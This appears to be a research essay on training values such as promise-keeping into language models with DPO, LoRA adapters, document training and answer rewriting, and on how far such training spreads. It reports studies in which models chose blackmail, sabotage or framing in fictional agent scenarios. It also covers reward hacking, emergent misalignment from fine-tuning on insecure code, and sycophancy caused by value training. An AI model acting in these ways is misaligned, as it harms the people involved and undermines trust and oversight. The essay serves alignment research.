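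Suppose that in every training pair, "stay" is preferred to "go", and that the shared part $b$ has length ½. The product of hidden vectors is about 1.25 for a new prompt in the same cluster. For a prompt about an unrelated value, it is still about 0.25 because of the shared part. Training therefore also shifts the model toward "stay" on unrelated prompts, about a fifth as fast as on prompts about promises.

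If half of the training pairs come from the opposite cluster and prefer "go", their effects on the unrelated prompt cancel those of the first half, while both halves raise the margins for the trained value. This is another reason to include pairs in which keeping a promise means going out, or in which keeping one would be wrong. This result comes from the simplified model, and it is only a conjecture that the effects cancel as fully when LoRA changes many layers.

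### Choosing values that fit together

Liu and colleagues found another way to predict the result of training on several values. They picked 64 sets of six values at random, choosing the sets to cover a wide range of similarity, and trained Qwen3-8B on each set with DPO. To represent a value, they subtracted the model's average activations on answers that oppose it from those on answers that support it. A set's coherence is the average cosine similarity between these vectors:

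$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The sum covers all 15 pairs of the six values. The researchers then inserted a message that violated the trained values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models trained on more coherent sets of values returned more often, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Computing coherence from written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

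Compatible values may support one another. But training on six similar values also resembles training on one value with six times as much data, which would be more effective for the reason Im and Li give. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a developer who wants to combine promise-keeping with other values can compute the values' vectors before training and look for pairs that point in opposite directions.

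### Teaching reasons along with answers

Preference pairs show which answer is better but not why. In 2026, several groups tried to teach the reason more directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in fictional scenarios where an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model took one of these actions in 22% of runs.

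Researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the harmful option. This only lowered the rate of harmful choices to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction to think about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still avoided the harmful option but usually explained why. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

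A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. The assistant in these examples uses no tools and has nothing at stake. The value still carried over from advice to action, as it would have to for a promise adapter. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment than models trained on scenarios close to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

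Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than demonstrations. The evidence fits this but doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the behavior. The added instructions also made the assistant more open with people and more willing to defer to them, so the transcripts differed in the assistant's actions as well as its reasons. Most of the benefit of the advice dataset depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%. Rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanation.

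The study also has no DPO condition, so it can't show that explained answers work better than preference pairs. A developer could test whether reasons help DPO by training models on three versions of the same pairs, in which both the preferred and rejected answers include no reason, a relevant reason, or irrelevant text of the same length as the reason. In the concert pair, only the version with relevant reasons would mention that the friend has turned down other help. If the model trained with relevant reasons handles promises to lenders better than the one trained without reasons, and the model trained with irrelevant text doesn't, the reasons probably caused the improvement.

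### Teaching a value through documents

Developers can also train a model on articles, stories and reports that describe how an assistant behaves and why. They have a language model write these synthetic documents, then train on them as ordinary text, before or alongside training on conversations. For promise-keeping, one document might be a story about an assistant that keeps Ana's booking despite the better offer, including what it considered.

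Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Claude's constitution with stories about well-behaved AI systems, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not feature blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. These figures come from a different starting point than the 22% above, so they don't show whether documents or advice work better.

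The models also learned the facts of the constitution better from documents than from the same content in question-and-answer form, though the two formats were closer on open-ended questions. Document training therefore teaches a model about a value more easily than it teaches the model to act on that value. Even after this training, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think", so developers should phrase test questions both ways.

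*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It used a rank-64 adapter to train Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend) as compatible with good behaviour. The aim was to stop a model that learns to reward hack from becoming worse in other ways. The training did not achieve this, although the documents contained 200 million tokens, about 250 times as many as the answers in 10,000 promise pairs.

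The two results may differ because of the models, the documents or the later training. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* had to change how the model interpreted a bad behaviour that it then learned, whereas Anthropic's later training was consistent with its documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites work in which documents that linked specific behaviours to an underlying value improved how later fine-tuning generalized. It seems reasonable to expect documents that support the preference pairs to help more than documents meant to limit the damage from other data, but no study here tests this directly.

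### Broad changes from a tiny adapter

The clearest evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread comes from unwanted changes. Liu and colleagues recount that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models became severely misaligned on matters unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced the same effect by training a rank-1 LoRA adapter on any of five narrow datasets.

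A rank-1 adapter on one attention matrix of LLaMA-2 7B would have 8,192 weights, compared with 12.6 million in the small adapter from the section on LoRA. A low rank does not keep a change narrow, and a developer needs other evidence to conclude that a low rank is the reason a value fails to carry over.

A good value may not spread as easily as the bad behavior in these experiments did. The training data showed clearly bad conduct, which may suggest a whole character more strongly than a sensible answer about a concert does. The experiments also trained models to imitate examples, and DPO might behave differently. Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is, and *An Emergent Mirage* examines that question by putting models through three successive rounds of fine-tuning.

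OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved behaviour outside the training distribution and made models harder to steer towards harm, whether by prompts or by further fine-tuning. However, this work did not use DPO, and OpenAI was assessing its own method.

Attempts to repair an unwanted change can also fail to generalize. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work in which later fine-tuning removed misaligned behaviour from chat-like settings but not from others. If an adapter trained on promises makes a model manipulative and further training appears to fix this, the developer should repeat the tests with tools and long tasks before concluding that the fix worked.

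### Effects on other values and on knowledge

Training on good values can also have bad effects. Arora and colleagues' DPO adapters are the closest match to a promise adapter. According to Liu and colleagues, Arora and colleagues found that training on a variety of beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. Liu and colleagues also cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who trained models to be warmer and more empathetic and found that they made substantially more errors.

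Flattery is a particular risk for promise-keeping. A user who has already decided to break a promise may want reassurance, and an adapter that made the model more agreeable would make it more likely to give that reassurance. Ordinary promise questions won't reveal this, because in most of them the user doesn't say what they hope to hear. The developer can ask each question three times, with the user leaning towards keeping the promise, towards breaking it, and neither way, and see how far the advice follows the user.

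The training can also weaken a model's skills. Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on their three value-related characters and found notable losses only in the malicious one, but their table shows others. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is awkward for the flourishing character, which is supposed to tell hard truths. Llama's flourishing version also scored 1 to 3 points lower than the original on all five benchmarks. Some scores rose, including Qwen's on a test of common sense, which went from 59.5% to about 70%.

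One way to protect knowledge is to leave the model alone and change its answers afterwards. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, keep the original model frozen and train a second, smaller model to rewrite its answers. They built a dataset for this called VCR-45K, which has 45,442 examples, each with an original answer, a target profile of Schwartz values and a rewritten answer. They trained the rewriter with GRPO, using the reward

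$$R = \big[\cos(v_{\text{answer}}, v_{\text{target}}) + 1\big] + R_{\text{cons}}$$

The first part measures how well the answer's values match the target. The second, $R_{\text{cons}}$, measures how far the original and rewritten answers imply each other, which discourages invented facts and lost information.

The rewriter scored 0.87 for consistency, compared with 0.84 for the best prompted model, GPT-4o-mini. Its match with the target values rose from 0.67 to 0.71. Gemini 3 Pro matched the values slightly better, at 0.75 to 0.76, but its consistency was only 0.49 in one setting. Chen and colleagues see their method as the best compromise.

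For some values, however, a low consistency score is the right result. If the original answer recommends the concert, a rewrite that recommends helping the friend can't imply the same thing. The reward therefore encourages the rewriter to keep the recommendation and present it with more concern for the friend. The method suits values that affect emphasis or framing better than values that should change a decision. It guarantees that the first model keeps its knowledge, but the rewriter can still introduce errors.

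### What might decide how far a change spreads

The best-supported explanation for how far the gain carries is similarity inside the model. In Im and Li's theory, training on a preference pair affects the model's responses to prompts with similar hidden vectors. Liu and colleagues' activation-based predictions also support this explanation, though their correlation with the observed effects was only about half the best possible score for predictions of that kind, 0.89.

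A second explanation is that a model learns a character when that character would explain the training data well. Insecure code that nobody asked for might suggest a careless or hostile assistant, and advice that weighs several people's interests might suggest a thoughtful one. This would fit both emergent misalignment and the suppression of opposite traits in character training. Relatedly, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, as if part of its training applied only to "Claude". This explanation remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments changed the character suggested by the data while holding everything else fixed.

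Variety in the training data probably also matters. In reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat requests. The tools were never useful for the task, but behaviour in the agent scenarios improved somewhat faster. A simple experiment could test this for DPO by adding a list of tools to some promise prompts and a company's instructions to others. Reasons may also widen a change by connecting examples that look different on the surface, though this is conjecture. If they do, the effects of a wrong or one-sided reason should spread just as well.

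### Remedies in order of cost

A developer should start with the remedy that addresses the failure with the least new data, training and computing, and re-test before trying the next one. The order below is a judgement about these requirements.

| Remedy | Main cost | What to re-test first |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the adapter's strength or return to an earlier saved version | None beyond testing | Whether the wanted gain survives, and whether flattery falls |
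| Add pairs with reversed answers, new topics, tool lists and varied system prompts | A few hundred pairs and another DPO run | Harmful promises, advice about leisure, honesty |
| Give relevant reasons in both answers | Rewriting every pair | Length, moralizing, respect for the user's own decision |
| Add pairs from the new domain, labelled by a larger model | New prompts and many generated answers | Variety of wording, refusals of dangerous requests |
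| Add a stage of self-description after DPO | Thousands of generated texts and an SFT run | Truthfulness, common sense, willingness to play a role on request |
| Train on documents before DPO | Millions of tokens, then training on conversations | Factual knowledge, following instructions, use of tools |
| Rewrite the answers of a frozen model | A second model that runs on every answer | Whether recommendations change, and new factual errors |

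If the adapter does badly in only one domain, it may be worth trying labelled pairs from that domain before rewriting the data more generally. If the adapter already changes too much, documents and self-descriptions are poor choices because they are meant to broaden a change.

After any remedy, the developer should also repeat a fixed set of tests on values and skills it did not mean to change. Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values from real conversations into four groups by how a model represents them. The groups cover care for the user's relationships and feelings; careful reasoning and good work; the welfare of society and other people; and professional conduct and intellectual honesty. Choosing five values from each group, 20 in all, would be a reasonable way to select the values to test. Mathematics, factual questions, refusals of dangerous requests and a short task with tools would cover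 the main skills. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses a similar division, with 240 broad prompts, four answers to each, and separate tests in 12 narrow settings.

When 20 values are tested at the usual 5% threshold, at least one false alarm is likely even if the adapter changed none of them (a 64% chance if the tests are independent). The developer should therefore repeat any test that shows a change, using new questions and an adapter trained from another random seed. If the value changes again, it needs new training pairs. Otherwise, it can stay on the list for the next test.
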